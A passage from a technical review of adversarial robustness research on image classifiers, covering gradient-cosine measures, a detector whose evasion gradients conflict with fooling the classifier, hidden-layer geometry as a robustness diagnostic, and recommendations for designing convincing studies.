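A falling cosine is informative in these runs because the architecture, data and attack stay fixed. Comparing different networks is much harder. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports two cosines for CIFAR-10 networks. The first is between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. The second is between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the adversarial example that DeepFool finds, where both gradients are of the difference between the logits of the original and wrong classes. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

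| Training method | FGSM and PGD | Image and adversarial example | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ResNet-18) | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0% |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0% |
| FGSM training, not collapsed | 0.70 | 0.84 | 26% |
| Penalty on large input derivatives | 0.674 | 0.91 | 10% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 0.676 | 0.51 | 57% |
| Feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training | 0.48 | 0.21 | 39% |

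The cosine between FGSM and PGD clearly separates the collapsed network from the intact one, but it is almost the same for a network with 10 per cent robust accuracy and one with 57 per cent. It is lower for feature scattering than for the derivative penalty, although the feature scattering network is more robust. The collapsed and ordinary networks both have values near 0.07, so the cosine also can't distinguish a failed defence from no defence.

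The cosine between the gradients at the image and at the adversarial example is closer to the reversal cosine, but it performs worse. Its highest value in the table is for the network with 10 per cent robust accuracy. The paper suggests two reasons. The result depends on how well DeepFool works on each network, and a robust network's boundary is further from the image, so the gradient can turn more before the attack reaches it. Greater robustness can therefore lower the cosine.

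The same paper warns that values from different architectures aren't directly comparable and recommends first measuring a known robust network of the same architecture. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) also found an imperfect correlation between gradient alignment and robustness. One possible reason it gives is that a linear approximation predicted robustness well for only a minority of the datasets and training methods.

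Training for alignment does not produce the most robust networks either. GradAlign remains a common point of comparison, for instance in *SORA* (2026). In the results that Pan compiled for CIFAR-10, GradAlign had a robust accuracy of 48.0 per cent under AutoAttack. Nine of the 18 other published fast methods did better, and the best reached 50.1 per cent.

### Conflicting gradients in a detector

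An attacker who faces a detector wants to fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low. If the gradients for these two aims point in opposite directions, progress on one undoes progress on the other. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues measured this conflict in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) for a detector that combines two scores. Recovery Testing reconstructs the classifier's earlier layers from its last hidden layer and treats unusual errors as suspicious. Logit-layer Testing measures how much the output changes, relative to the hidden layers, when the image is mildly altered.

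On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for which PGD had already fooled a ResNet-110, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering the Recovery Testing score had a median cosine of −0.762, an angle of about 140 degrees. The cosine was negative for 99.8 per cent of the images, and half were between −0.846 and −0.651. For Logit-layer Testing the median was 0.088, so only lowering the Recovery Testing score conflicted consistently with fooling the classifier.

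On clean images, the median cosine for Recovery Testing was −0.031, but this doesn't show that the underlying gradients are unrelated. The detector squares its normalised score, so an unusually small reconstruction error also counts as suspicious, and the gradient for lowering the squared score reverses direction when the error passes its typical value. About half of clean images lie on each side of that value, so even gradients that consistently conflict could produce a mixture of positive and negative cosines with a median near zero. Logit-layer Testing also had a median near zero on clean images, at −0.070, but a quarter of the images had cosines below −0.614.

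A cosine of −0.762 suggests that evading this detector is hard, but it doesn't rule evasion out. Unless the gradients for fooling the classifier and evading the detector are exactly opposite, some direction makes progress on both aims. At −0.762, a small step in the best shared direction makes about 35 per cent as much progress on each aim as an equal step devoted to that aim alone. The measurement also comes from images that PGD produced without regard to the detector. An attacker who considers both aims from the start will follow a different path and may end where the gradients conflict less.

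The direct tests fit this caution. Yun and colleagues' detector separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly when the attacks were ordinary AutoAttack examples. They also ran attacks against the classifier and detector together, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the detector set to flag 5 per cent of clean images by mistake. In that test, the classifier gave the right label, or the detector caught the attack, for only 20.7 to 23.4 per cent of images. Adaptive attacks have also defeated several earlier detectors, despite the same tension between fooling the classifier and avoiding detection.

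Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the combined figure to between 93.3 and 93.6 per cent. The cosine of −0.762 came from the classifier without adversarial training, so it can't explain the much higher figure.

### Distances inside the network

The geometry of a network's hidden layers may be a better guide to robustness than angles between pixel changes. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 had adversarial training, one for each combination of three single-step attacks, five size limits and three random seeds.

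The three attacks use the same gradient but scale it differently. One is FGSM, another scales the gradient to a chosen L2 length, and the third scales it so that its largest entry equals the limit. For each network, the last hidden layer's responses to clean and attacked images were compressed to three dimensions and compared. One measure was how far each attacked image had moved, relative to the typical distance between clean images. The other was how often its clean version was still among its ten nearest clean neighbours.

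They report that ranking defences by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by geometry. When each network was tested against the attack it had trained on, the networks trained with largest-entry scaling usually lost the least accuracy. But at the three highest limits, their representations moved furthest, averaged over all the attacks.

The attacks were not equally strong, however. The results at the second-highest limit, 16/255 for FGSM and largest-entry scaling, show what this does to the ranking:

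| Training attack | L2 length of that attack | Accuracy lost under that attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under L2 scaling | Accuracy under largest-entry scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.33 | 18.6 points | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| L2 scaling | 0.76 | 22.0 points | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| Largest-entry scaling | 0.32 | 8.9 points | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

The networks trained with largest-entry scaling looked best because the perturbations in their own attack were only a quarter as long as FGSM's. Under any attack that all the networks faced, they were the least accurate of the three defended groups. Their defence is therefore the weakest by both accuracy and geometry when the attacks are the same, so most of the disagreement between the two measures comes from unequal tests. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that equal nominal limits gave tests of unequal difficulty,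 and suggest matching the actual size of the perturbations in future work.

Measuring the shift in a hidden layer adds some information about how a network responds, but it doesn't give the distance to the decision boundary. The last hidden layer of these networks has 64 values, and the label depends on only nine independent differences between the ten logits. At least 55 independent directions in that layer have no effect on the label, so the size of a shift alone doesn't show whether the label changes. The accuracies are also limited evidence of robustness, because each network was trained on only 1,000 images and tested only against single-step attacks.

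### Designing a convincing study

A study of angles and robustness should define both perturbations and explain what the sign of the cosine means. A negative cosine indicates opposition in the detector study, but a positive one does when the measure is the reversal cosine. A study should also state whether the cosine is computed on pixel values or after the network has rescaled its input, and whether each perturbation uses gradient signs or raw gradients.

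All the attacks should run on the same images, with enough steps for each to converge. Researchers can test convergence by doubling the number of steps and adding starting points until the perturbations stop getting noticeably shorter. For each attack, they can then report how many images they tried, how many of those attempts succeeded and how the perturbation lengths changed during the search. This would show whether a low cosine comes from the attack itself or from stopping it too early.

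Studies should compare the cosine between each attack and its correction with the cosines of mismatched pairs that have the same original and wrong classes. When the cosine is between gradients within one network, an intact network of the same architecture is a better baseline. Studies should report histograms or quantiles with every mean, and the lengths of the attack and correction with every cosine. The length of the shortest known attack on each image is also useful because it shows how indirect the measured attack was. The share of labels restored should be reported separately, since corrections nearly perpendicular to the attack can still restore labels.

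Robust accuracy has to be measured in a separate test, in which the attacker knows the whole defence and optimises against it. The static model should be tested with equally strong attacks, including one that uses only labels. Croce and colleagues found that the apparent gains of several test-time defences disappeared in this kind of comparison.

The remaining test is whether the angle predicts robust accuracy. Researchers could measure both on many networks, fit the relation on some of them and predict the robust accuracy of the rest. Five networks are too few, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 30 independently trained networks, the threshold falls to about 0.36. Researchers should also compare these predictions with those of a simpler rule based only on the length of the shortest known attack. If adding the cosine of the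 angle to that rule doesn't improve its predictions, the angle has no value as a measure of robustness, though it may still help to explain how a particular attack or correction works.
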